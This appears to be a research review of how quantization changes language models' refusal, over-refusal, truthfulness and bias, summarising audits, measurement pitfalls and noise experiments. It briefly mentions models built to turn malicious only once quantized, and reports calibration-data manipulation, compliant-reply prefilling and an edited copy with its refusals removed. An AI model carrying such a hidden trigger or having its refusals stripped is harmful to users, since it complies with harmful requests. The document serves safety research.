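# Quantization and the safety behaviour of language models: accidental changes and deliberately triggered ones

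## What quantization does to a model, and which behaviours count as safety

Quantization makes a language model smaller by storing its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, at lower precision. Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 32 bits each, which is called "full precision". A quantized copy typically uses 2 to 8 bits per weight, and at 4 bits each weight can take only sixteen values. The reduction in size determines which hardware can run the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, takes up 14.96 GiB at 16 bits and 4.58 GiB in a common 4-bit format, according to the documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. The 16-bit version would fill nearly all the memory of a 16 GB laptop, while the 4-bit version would leave most of it free.

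The people who test a model and the people who run it therefore often handle different weights. A developer tests the full-precision weights and publishes them on a model hub such as Hugging Face. Someone else, often with no link to the developer, makes and uploads a 4-bit copy, which users download. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, observes that making the copy often takes a single command, and that people usually check only whether it is still capable. They assume that it still refuses the same requests. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report more than 70,000 models on Hugging Face in just one family of llama.cpp formats, with over 100 million downloads. One original can have dozens of such copies. Here, "build" means one copy, made by one method at one setting.

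This arrangement raises two questions. First, does quantization done in good faith change whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully or treats social groups alike, even when the model keeps its general ability? Audits of refusal have produced conflicting results. Second, can someone build a model that behaves well at full precision but maliciously once another person quantizes it? Researchers have built such models. The accidental changes and the attacks both depend on the same arithmetic, which an example with four weights can show.

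### Rounding one block of weights

Quantization methods divide a model's weights into small blocks, often of 32 or 64, and round each block separately. The plainest rule is round-to-nearest. In the form that appears in *LQ-LoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning quantized models, it first computes a scale *s* for the block from its largest weight and the number of bits *b*:

*s* = max|*w*| / (2^(*b*−1) − 1)

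The quantizer divides every weight in a block by a scale, *s*, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores that number. Whoever runs the model multiplies the stored number by *s* to get an approximate weight back. For a block with the weights 0.70, 0.33, −0.12 and 0.04, the scale at 4 bits is 0.70 / 7, which gives steps of 0.1.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Whole number in the file | Value after quantization | Rounding error |
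|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.04 |

The rounding error is the quantized weight minus the original one. Original values from 0.25 to 0.35 all round to 0.3, so this range is the rounding interval of 0.3. Its ends are halfway to the neighbouring quantized values, 0.2 and 0.4.

Suppose further training moves the second weight from 0.33 to 0.27. Both values round to 0.3, so the weight in the quantized copy stays the same. A much smaller move, from 0.34 to 0.36, crosses the rounding boundary at 0.35, so the quantized weight jumps from 0.3 to 0.4 and a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.1. Developers train a behaviour into or out of a model by changing its weights, but if the scales stay the same, only changes that cross a rounding boundary affect the quantized copy.

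The largest weight sets the step size for every weight that shares its scale. If the first weight were 1.40 instead of 0.70, the steps would be 0.2 wide and the unchanged second weight would round to 0.4. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) describe this problem for whole matrices in *LLM.int8()*. When all the values share one scale, a single outlier reduces the precision of the rest. Using a separate scale for each small block limits the effect to the outlier's own block, but takes more storage. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) calculate in *QLoRA* that a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. That overhead is one reason "4-bit" files hold more than four bits per weight. The 4.58 GiB build of Llama 3.1 8B averages 4.89 bits per weight, and its format also keeps some layers at higher precision.

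A standard approximation treats the error as equally likely to fall anywhere between minus half a step and plus half a step. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) sets it out for llama.cpp's formats. For a step Δ, the variance is Δ²/12, so steps of 0.1 give a typical error of about 0.03. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter. The approximation helps predict how large the errors are, but not how thousands of them, each with its own sign, together affect a model's replies.

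The signs of these rounding errors depend on the method. The rounding formula in *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides the largest weight by 8, whereas the formula above divides by 7. The steps in the example block shrink to 0.0875, so 0.33 becomes 0.35, an error of +0.02 instead of −0.03. Two builds with 4 bits per weight can therefore push the same weight in opposite directions.

### Methods, and who applies them

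Some quantization methods are light enough for users to run themselves. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) puts LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 in this group. None of the three needs sample text, and common software libraries apply them to downloaded full-precision weights on the user's machine.

- LLM.int8() stores most values at 8 bits and keeps a few outlier dimensions at 16, which roughly halves the memory a model needs.
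- NF4 has sixteen levels, packed more densely near zero because trained weights cluster there in roughly a bell curve. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of the energy use of quantized models, describes it as working on blocks of, for example, 64 weights.
- FP4 uses the levels of an ordinary 4-bit floating-point number. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues found that NF4 preserves performance better.

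These methods do not require a quantized file to exist before a user loads the model, so a model hub or an auditor may be able to inspect only the original in advance.

Most of the ready-made builds that people download come from third parties. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Its most popular types are the k-quants, which range from 2 to 6 bits and set each block's scale by searching for a small rounding error. In the name Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits, the K marks the family, and the M ("medium") indicates how many layers get more bits than that. The i-quants, another GGUF family, use sample text to keep the model's internal signals close to the original's, and they reach sizes near 2 bits per weight. The basic k-quant algorithm doesn't depend on sample data, and Egashira, Staab and colleagues describe k-quants this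 way. But the llama.cpp tool also accepts an "importance matrix" computed from sample text, and its documentation highly recommends one. Two files labelled Q4_K_M can therefore differ even if they were made from the same original.

GPTQ and AWQ both need sample text, and usually one party runs them once and distributes the quantized model. GPTQ works layer by layer, adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for rounding errors in the others. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports reducing the weights of 175-billion-weight models to 3 or 4 bits each in about four hours on one graphics processor. AWQ uses the sample text to find the roughly 1% of weights that matter most to the output, and rescales them so that rounding distorts them less.

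Developers also quantize their own models. OpenAI carried out the later stages of training its gpt-oss models with most of the weights already in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format that takes 4.25 bits per weight with its scales. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this lets the larger model fit on a single 80 GB graphics processor and the smaller one run in 16 GB of memory. Because the developer trained the low-precision weights themselves, there need not be a gap between a tested original and an untested copy. Other developers publish quantized builds next to the full-precision weights. The Chinese company Alibaba usually releases its Qwen models in 4-, 5-, 6- and 8-bit GGUF builds, and holds back any variant that "just does not work". Anyone can also convert an existing model to MXFP4, as Kaya did with three.

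### Refusal, over-refusal, truthfulness and bias

Developers give a chat model most of its safety behaviour in the last stages of training, after it has learned language and facts. Tests of general ability, such as school mathematics or multiple-choice knowledge questions, measure little or none of this behaviour. Four safety behaviours recur in the research on quantization.

Refusal means declining a harmful request, and the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. AdvBench, a long-established test set, consists of several hundred short harmful instructions in plain wording. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised with tactics that real users have tried to stop a model from refusing. Kaya found that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, complied at full precision with 6.4% of a set of direct harmful requests and with 45.0% of a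 sample from WildJailbreak. A model that almost never complies with plain requests can hardly become more cautious on them, so a test made only of plain requests can miss a change that jailbreaks would reveal.

Over-refusal is the opposite fault, declining harmless requests. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a paper on how models represent danger internally, points out that superficially harmful wording often triggers it. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this kind, similar to asking how to kill a computer process, and WildJailbreak also includes harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Over-refusal is common even before quantization. The three small models in Kaya's study refused between 17% and 26% of the XSTest safe prompts at full precision, counting partial refusals. Quantization can weaken or strengthen refusal, so a study needs both harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful prompts alone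 can't show whether a quantized model that refuses more of them has become better at recognising harm or is refusing more requests of every kind.

Truthfulness here means not repeating falsehoods, especially popular ones. TruthfulQA tests it with questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Truthfulness is partly a matter of safety and partly one of ability, since a model can fail such a question because it no longer knows the answer or because it repeats the misconception. Kurt, for example, includes TruthfulQA among ordinary quality benchmarks, alongside mathematics and instruction-following.

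A model is biased when its answer depends on someone's social group and nothing in the question justifies that. The BBQ benchmark gives the model a short passage about people from different groups and asks which of them did something. In many questions the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is to say so, and a model that names the stereotyped person shows bias.

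### How people check a build

Most people who make or choose a build look at perplexity rather than any of these test sets. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The model's loss on the text is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Likelihood loss is the increase in the model's loss when a build replaces the original. In Kurt's measurements on a standard set of Wikipedia text, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a perplexity of 7.32 at 16 bits, 7.96 in the 3-bit format Q3_K_M and 8.96 in the smaller Q3_K_S. Those increases correspond to likelihood losses of about 0.08 and 0.20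 per token.

Perplexity is widely used in the field because it needs no human labels and can reveal damage that a multiple-choice test might miss. Frantar and colleagues call it a very stringent metric, and Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues chose it because it is highly sensitive to degradation from quantization. Debian's manual for the llama.cpp tool describes the 4-bit format Q4_0 by its size and the 0.4685 it adds to the perplexity of Llama-3-8B. The uploader of *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a set of extremely compressed builds of a very large Chinese model, also compares them by perplexity, and warns that figures published elsewhere for the same model are not comparable because they generally omit the measurement set-up. Another page of llama.cpp documentation ranks builds by a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a build's next-token probabilities are from those of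 the 16-bit model.

Perplexity is a weak check on safety, though, because it averages over thousands of tokens of harmless prose, whereas a refusal usually depends on the first few tokens of a reply to an unusual request. A build could predict encyclopaedia articles almost as well as its original and still begin its replies to harmful requests differently. Kurt notes that perplexity does not fully capture safety-relevant behaviour, and according to Qwen's documentation, the usual Wikipedia text is a poor test for instruction-tuned models. To find out whether a build still refuses harmful requests, testers have to give it such requests and read its replies.

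A study can produce thousands of replies, so researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that labels each reply as, for example, refusing or complying. A simpler method searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but it misreads a reply that apologises and then helps anyway. Judge models also make errors. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand, without knowing which build had written each one, and compared the labels with those of a 14-billion-weight judge. The two agreed on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for the three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Kaya had stopped each reply at 128 tokens, and much of the gap came from replies cut off just as they began to comply. Kaya tended to label these harmful, while the judge tended to do so only if the harmful content itself appeared. A refusal rate therefore depends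 on the judge and the reply length as well as the model, which makes comparing rates across studies risky.

Within one study, the cleanest comparison gives the same *n* prompts to a build and to its original. Let *a* be the number of prompts on which only the build complies, and *b* the number on which only the original does. The shift in compliance, (*a* − *b*)/*n* in percentage points, measures whether the build has become more or less compliant overall. The churn, (*a* + *b*)/*n*, is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction.

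Quantization can change the labels on individual replies while barely changing the overall rate of harmful ones. Kaya made 8-bit builds of the three models, which predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, and gave each of them 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. For Qwen2.5-3B, churn, the share of prompts whose label changed, was 9.6%, but the rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.7 points, because 29 replies changed towards harm and 25 away from it. Churn was 10.1% and 3.0% for the other two models, and none of the three shifts in the harmful-reply rate differed clearly from zero. Random sampling did not cause the changes, because the models always chose the most probable next token, and in a check on two of them the original weights reproduced 100 out of 100 replies exactly. Tiny rounding errors had altered an early token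 in some replies, which changed the text that followed. Starting the reply for the model leaves many answers near the boundary between complying and refusing, so churn may well be lower on ordinary prompts. Even so, a few examples in which the original refuses and the quantized copy complies are weak evidence that quantization has damaged a model, since a build with no overall shift will also produce them, along with nearly as many changes in the other direction.

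## Audits of refusal in ordinary quantized models

An audit of refusal gives the same harmful requests to a model and its quantized builds and compares how many each declines. Some 2024 studies looked at safety more broadly. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues) scored compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness and found moderate quantization largely benign, according to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu and colleagues) covered 8- and 4-bit builds of three models from the Llama 2 generation and argued that perplexity is a poor guide to safety after compression. Its test sets measured toxic text, social bias and truthfulness, not refusal. Also in 2024, Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than their originals,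 according to *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025).

### Four methods on two models

Kharinaev and colleagues wanted questions hard enough to reveal differences between builds. They took questions from an existing set, XSafety, and asked GPT-4o ten times per question how likely a model would be to decline it on ethical grounds. They kept the questions that scored above 50% and removed poor ones by hand, which left 1,067. A judge model, Gemma 2 27B, labelled the replies and agreed with human labels 92% of the time. The outcome measure is the share of safe replies, counting both refusals and harmless answers.

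| Build | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safe replies | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK rounds most weights to an even grid and leaves the most important ones unquantized. QuIP# and AQLM replace small groups of weights with entries from a shared codebook. At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest of the three methods on Llama and the least safe on Mistral, where AWQ did best. The 2-bit AQLM build of Llama gave more safe replies than the 4-bit QuIP# build, so using fewer bits did not always reduce safety. According to Kaya, an expanded version of the audit covered 66 quantized variants and again found no method consistently safest.

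A quantized model can also give fewer safe replies because more of its output is nonsense. Five linguists labelled replies from four versions of Llama. They rated 78.8% of the replies from the 2-bit QuIP# version as safe, compared with 90.6% for the original. About half of the drop came from unsafe replies, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and most of the rest came from gibberish and repetition, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

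The same audit gives a good reason to distrust multiple-choice tests of safety, since it suggests that a model can recognise the safe option and still help with a harmful request. The audit included an "abliterated" Llama, a full-precision copy edited to remove its refusals. On SafetyBench, where a model picks the safe answer from a list, this copy averaged 73.9%, the same as the original. On the open questions, 63% of its replies were safe, compared with 93% for the original.

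### Calibration data

Some quantization methods need example data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the content of that data matters before proposing a repair in *Q-resafe*. They made three sets of ten examples each. One held ordinary helpful conversations, another paired harmful instructions with harmful answers, and the last paired harmless-looking instructions with replies designed to make the model compliant. They used each set to quantize Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, and measured the attack success rate, here the share of AdvBench instructions that a quantized model carried out.

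At full precision Llama-2-7B-Chat carried out 0.3%. Its 4-bit AQLM build carried out 18.5% after the ordinary examples, 75.5% after the indirectly harmful ones and 77.4% after the directly harmful ones. QLoRA, which trains a small add-on to the quantized weights, gave 42.3%, 83.4% and 85.3%. Gemma moved the same way from a baseline of 9.2%, reaching 25.3%, 69.9% and 55.4% under AQLM. (For a few settings the paper's text and its table give different figures. These come from the table.)

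Chen and colleagues ran AQLM, QLoRA and LLM-QAT with fine-tuning on the ten examples, so the models were trained as well as rounded. They note that slight fine-tuning can weaken the safety of a full-precision model. But they compared their quantized models with the untouched original, not with an original fine-tuned on the same ten examples, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from training and how much from rounding. It also offers little evidence about the sample text that GPTQ and AWQ use, because those methods use the text to decide how to round and don't train the model to imitate it.

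AWQ is the only method in the study that involves no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested it differently, raising the sampling temperature to 0.95 to make the model's word choices more random, so the 42.4% in the table for the 4-bit Llama build is not comparable with the 0.3% from the other test. At the higher temperature, the original Llama already complied 29.8% of the time, so the increase was 12.6 points. Gemma's rate rose 8.5 points, from 9.4% to 17.9%.

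### Kadadekar's 51 builds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether people would approve unsafe builds if they checked safety only when a build's quality looked suspect. The audit covers 51 model–format pairs: six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights in up to seven GGUF formats, from 16 bits down to 2, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds. Six of the pairs serve as baselines. These are the 16-bit versions of the four smaller models and 8-bit builds of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

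Each build answered 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The quality prompts were harmless tasks such as summarising, coding and answering questions, and the main score was BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), one of two reports from a research project on the same 51 builds, lists the safety prompts as 100 AdvBench requests, 120 jailbreaks, 50 TruthfulQA questions and 198 BBQ questions. All the refusal changes that Kadadekar lists are multiples of 1/220, which is consistent with a refusal rate calculated over the 220 AdvBench requests and jailbreaks combined.

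Kadadekar calls a build "hidden-danger" if its quality score drops by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate drops by at least 10 points. A "near-hidden-danger" build may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine builds met the first definition and one met the second.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
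| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are among the nine. The other four, all of Qwen models, also lost between 14 and 48 points of refusal. The GGUF formats seem to change refusal far less. When a judge model labelled the replies, every Q4_K_M build stayed within 2.7 points of its baseline. The largest change was 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. However, one of the six Q4_K_M builds, that of Phi-2, failed the wider checks.

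Kadadekar also checked whether any quality score could stand in for a safety test, by correlating quality scores with safety scores across the formats within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Each correlation rests on a handful of builds, so the individual signs are uncertain, but a usable proxy would have correlated with safety in a more consistent direction across models.

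### Software, rising quality and keywords

The largest losses of refusal in this audit occurred in builds that were run in different software from the baselines. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds, including the baselines, in Ollama, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026) names this as a potential confound but does not separate the effect of the software from that of quantization. The software could matter a good deal because it wraps each request in a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A model learns to refuse inside that template, so it may refuse less when prompts arrive in a different one, even if its weights are unchanged. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same harmful requests would have separated the two effects, but Kadadekar loaded them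 there only to probe their internal signals.

All eleven builds that ran in Transformers lost at least 12 points of refusal, and no Q4_K_M build lost more than 3 when scored by the judge. This pattern could arise because AWQ and GPTQ damage refusal in every model or because the switch of software does. Kaya kept the software constant for one of the same models, Llama-3.2-3B, and tested it on jailbreaks. The AWQ build complied 1.0 point more often than the original, a difference well within the noise, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. The prompts and quantizing programs differed from Kadadekar's, so this isn't a replication, but it shows that neither method necessarily lowers this model's refusal rate by 20 points. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused far less than their baselines under the conditions tested, but how much of the loss comes from quantization remains open.

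The rise in quality is odd too, because rounding should not make a model better at summarising. The two Banterhearts reports give incompatible explanations. One says the Llama-3.2-1B build scored higher because it complied with harmful prompts and wrote long, coherent answers instead of short refusals, which can't be right because the quality prompts were harmless. The report on quality attributes the rise to degenerate, repetitive output that happens to score well. This is more plausible, though a different chat template could also have raised the score by changing the length or form of the answers. On either report's account, the score no longer measured quality, so these builds are poor examples of safety being damaged while quality stays intact. Kadadekar's rule includes them among the hidden-danger builds because it sets no upper limit on the quality change. If the change were limited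 to 2 points in either direction, five of the nine hidden-danger builds would remain, with refusal losses of 12 to 23 points.

The refusal changes in the table come from a keyword search, and the judge model often disagreed with it. For the GPTQ build of Phi-2, keywords found 3.2% refusals and the judge 41.9%. The widest gap, 65 points, occurred in a Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B. A constant error of this kind would do limited harm to a comparison between a build and its original. Abbas and colleagues show when the harm becomes serious. Let π be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of real refusals that a detector catches, and *c* the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone, with *f* for full precision and *q* for quantized. The measured change is then

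*m*<sub>q</sub> − *m*<sub>f</sub> = (*s*<sub>f</sub> + *c*<sub>f</sub> − 1)(π<sub>q</sub> − π<sub>f</sub>) + (*s*<sub>q</sub> − *s*<sub>f</sub>)π<sub>q</sub> − (*c*<sub>q</sub> − *c*<sub>f</sub>)(1 − π<sub>q</sub>)

The first term is the true change, scaled by how good the detector is. If the detector is better than chance, this scaling can shrink the change but not reverse it. The other two terms are zero unless the detector's errors differ between the original and the build, and they can create an apparent change where none exists.

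The worst case in Kadadekar's audit was Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ. Its refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 25.5% by keyword search, and from 100% to 55.7% according to the judge. If the judge is right and the keyword search never mistakes compliance for refusal, the search caught 94% of the original model's refusals but only 46% of the quantized model's. In the formula, the true loss of refusals contributes about 41 points to the fall in the keyword rate, and the search's lower catch rate contributes about 27. So roughly two-fifths of that fall reflects refusals in wording the search doesn't recognize, but the rest is still a very large loss.

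Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten flagged builds changed category. But the category does depend on which refusal rate the rule uses. The refusal rate of the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 13.6 percentage points when measured by keywords, but no Q3_K_S build's rate changed by more than 8.2 points under the first judge, so a rule based on that judge would not flag this build. Neither judge was checked against human labels.

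### Audits within one software library

Abbas and colleagues avoided the software problem by running every version of a model through the same library. They tested eight models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, on 520 AdvBench requests at 16 bits, 8 bits (LLM.int8()) and 4 bits (NF4). At 4 bits, four of the eight models refused significantly less often and none refused significantly more often. SmolLM2-1.7B changed most, with its refusal rate falling by 18.5 points. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by 0.4 points, compared with over 60 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds.

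The study's first keyword search, a typical list of 30 phrases applied to the first 200 characters of each reply, found only a third of the refusals in a sample that two people had labelled. The sample deliberately included known failures, such as refusals with a curly apostrophe that the list didn't match, but even without those the search found only 60%. A corrected version found 80%. To estimate the true change, Abbas and colleagues sorted all 12,480 AdvBench replies into four groups by the labels from the corrected search and a safety classifier. They then assumed that each group had the same share of refusals as the human labellers had found in the replies sampled from it.

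By this estimate, 4-bit quantization lowered refusal by 3.6 points across the eight models, compared with 4.7 points by the corrected keyword search. Harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points, from 28.0% to 30.6%. The estimate assumes that the human labels would divide each group in the same proportions at both precisions. If the harmful share within the groups were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the rise would disappear, and the labelled sample is too small to rule that out. WildGuard, a separate classifier that labels refusals and harmful replies, also found a drop in refusal, of 4.2 points, and a rise in harmful replies, of 3.9 points.

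At 8 bits, the average moved slightly the other way, towards refusal. The only significant change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, which refused about 10 points more often, whereas its 4-bit build refused 18.5 points less often. Testing a model at one bit width therefore doesn't show how it will respond to another.

The harmless prompts revealed changes that AdvBench did not. On average, the models declined 18.6% of the safe XSTest requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen2.5-1.5B declined almost every AdvBench request at both precisions.

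*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compares refusal with several other abilities under the same quantization. It tests Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, in 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats, and under AWQ, with 300 prompts per test. On SORRY-Bench, which measures how often a model fulfils unsafe requests, the 16-bit original complied with 14.7% of them, the 4-bit integer build with 19.0%, and the AWQ build with 11.0%. Neither build's difference from the original is clearly more than chance, because the margin of error is 5 to 6 points either way if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples. Compliance with requests for deception rose more clearly, from 42.7% to 53.7% in the 4-bit integer build. A second comparison of the original and the 4-bit build, with a different judge and 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, also found that compliance rose, from 35.9% to 44.1%. Both rates are more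 than twice those in the first comparison.

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, fulfilment of unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% in the 4-bit integer build. The model also solved fewer programming problems, down from 41% to 9%. Agnihotri and colleagues counted 42% of its replies to the unsafe requests as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% at 16 bits. Such replies aren't refusals, but they don't give harmful help either. This build would fail any ordinary quality check, so it is a different problem from the one Kadadekar looked for.

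Other recent work finds smaller effects. Abbas and colleagues report that Prasad and Pal (2026) varied quantization and sampling temperature together and found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on the safety of most models, and that temperature mattered more.

### Which replies change

Refusal rates alone don't show which refusals fail after quantization. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, studied this in sixteen language models by measuring the margin of a decision, which is the log-probability of the model's preferred option minus that of the next best. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision-making models, gives their rule as *m*′ ≈ *c*·*m* + *b*, where *m* is the margin before quantization, *m*′ is the margin afterwards, and *c* is usually less than one. For example, if *c* = 0.9 and *b* = −0.5,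 a margin of 2.0 shrinks to 1.3 and the decision stands, but a margin of 0.4 becomes −0.14 and the model switches to the other option. Wu and colleagues could predict from such a fit how many decisions would flip, and found that quantization affects some kinds of decision more than others.

The papers disagree about the form of the rule. In its own models, *Sirius-Tiamat* finds hardly any proportional shrinking, with *c* staying between 0.95 and 1.01 while *b* moves from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) instead treats the change as random noise with a typical size σ for each model and method, and tests this on reward models, which score other models' replies. Across 30 combinations of model and method, at least 89% of the flips came from decisions whose original margin was under 2σ. In all three accounts, near-ties flip and firm decisions mostly survive.

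Refusal seems to behave the same way. According to Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) found that the refusals that were weakest at full precision were the ones that broke at 4 bits. If that holds generally, the direction of a shift in refusal rate will depend partly on the prompts. On plain requests that a model nearly always declines, almost all changes must be from refusal to compliance, whereas on jailbreaks that it declines half the time, changes in the two directions can cancel out. Two correct audits of the same build could then produce different results because they used different prompts.

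In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park and colleagues (2026) tested refusals in GGUF builds by writing the beginning of a compliant reply into the model's turn. Anyone who runs a model locally can do this, because they control all the text it receives. Kaya reports that at 2 bits the failures were concentrated in the smallest models.

### Bits, formats and causes

The audits, ordered by model size, show no consistent relation between bits per weight and refusal. At about 4 bits, the effect ranges from a slight increase in refusal to a collapse.

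| Model size | Format | Bits | Refusal afterwards | Size of change, in points | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, 0.1–1.7B | LLM.int8() | 8 | Slightly stronger | Harmful compliance −1.0 | Abbas and colleagues |
| Eight models, 0.1–1.7B | NF4 | 4 | Weaker | Harmful compliance +2.6 | Abbas and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | 4 | Much weaker | Refusal −68 by keywords, −44 by judge; software also changed | Kadadekar |
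| Six models, 1.2–7.6B | Q4_K_M | 4.9 | Little change | Refusal within 2.7 by judge | Kadadekar |
| Qwen3-1.7B | INT4 | 4 | Much weaker | Compliance +20.9; 42% of replies incoherent | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | INT4 | 4 | Unclear | Compliance +4.3 | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | AWQ | 4 | Unclear | Compliance −3.7 | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | AWQ | 4 | Weaker | Compliance +12.6 at high temperature | Chen and colleagues |
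| Mistral-7B | QUIK | 4 | Weaker | Safe replies −8.4 | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QUIK | 4 | Little change | Safe replies +0.2 | Kharinaev and colleagues |

The largest changes occur in models with fewer than 2 billion weights, but the rows differ in prompts, judges and sampling as well as in size. None of the builds in the table comes from a model with more than about 8 billion weights, so the results don't show how a 70-billion-weight model would respond.

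Audits are also poorly suited to explaining the changes they detect. They compare finished builds, and two builds with the same nominal number of bits can differ in their rounding rule, their sample text, the layers they keep at higher precision and the software that runs them. If one build refuses less, the cause might be the size of the rounding error, its pattern, or a general loss of ability, as in the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model. To separate the effects of size and pattern, an experimenter has to change the same weights by the same amount without quantizing them, as Kaya did.

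## Experiments that compare rounding error with random error

When a quantized copy refuses less than its original, the size of the rounding error alone may explain the drop, or the drop may also depend on which weights changed and in which direction. In the second case, another copy with equally large errors could refuse as often as the original, or more often.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, compared rounding error with random error in tests of general ability. They measured how far 8-bit rounding moved the weights and activations (the signals passed between layers) of two BLOOM and two LLaMA models, then added random noise of the same total size to the original values. On a word-prediction test, the noise did about as much damage as real rounding in the BLOOM models and clearly more in the LLaMA models. Whether the noise followed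 a bell curve or a uniform distribution hardly mattered, but its placement mattered a great deal. Noise that was largest on the largest values did the least harm, while the same amount concentrated on small values almost completely destroyed performance. So even for general ability, the effect of an error depends on more than its size.

### Adding noise to a safety-trained model

Adding noise to a model's activations can also weaken its safety training, as Shahani and colleagues (2025), cited by Kaya, found in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*. They did not match the noise to any quantizer's error, so their result shows that safety training is fragile but not how the effect of rounding error compares with that of random error.

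Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested 4-bit weights and random weight noise on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last three columns give the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, as measured by two classifiers and a search for stock refusal phrases.

| Change to the weights | Perplexity | Average accuracy on 11 tasks | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Phrase search |
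|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit quantization | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weakest noise | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
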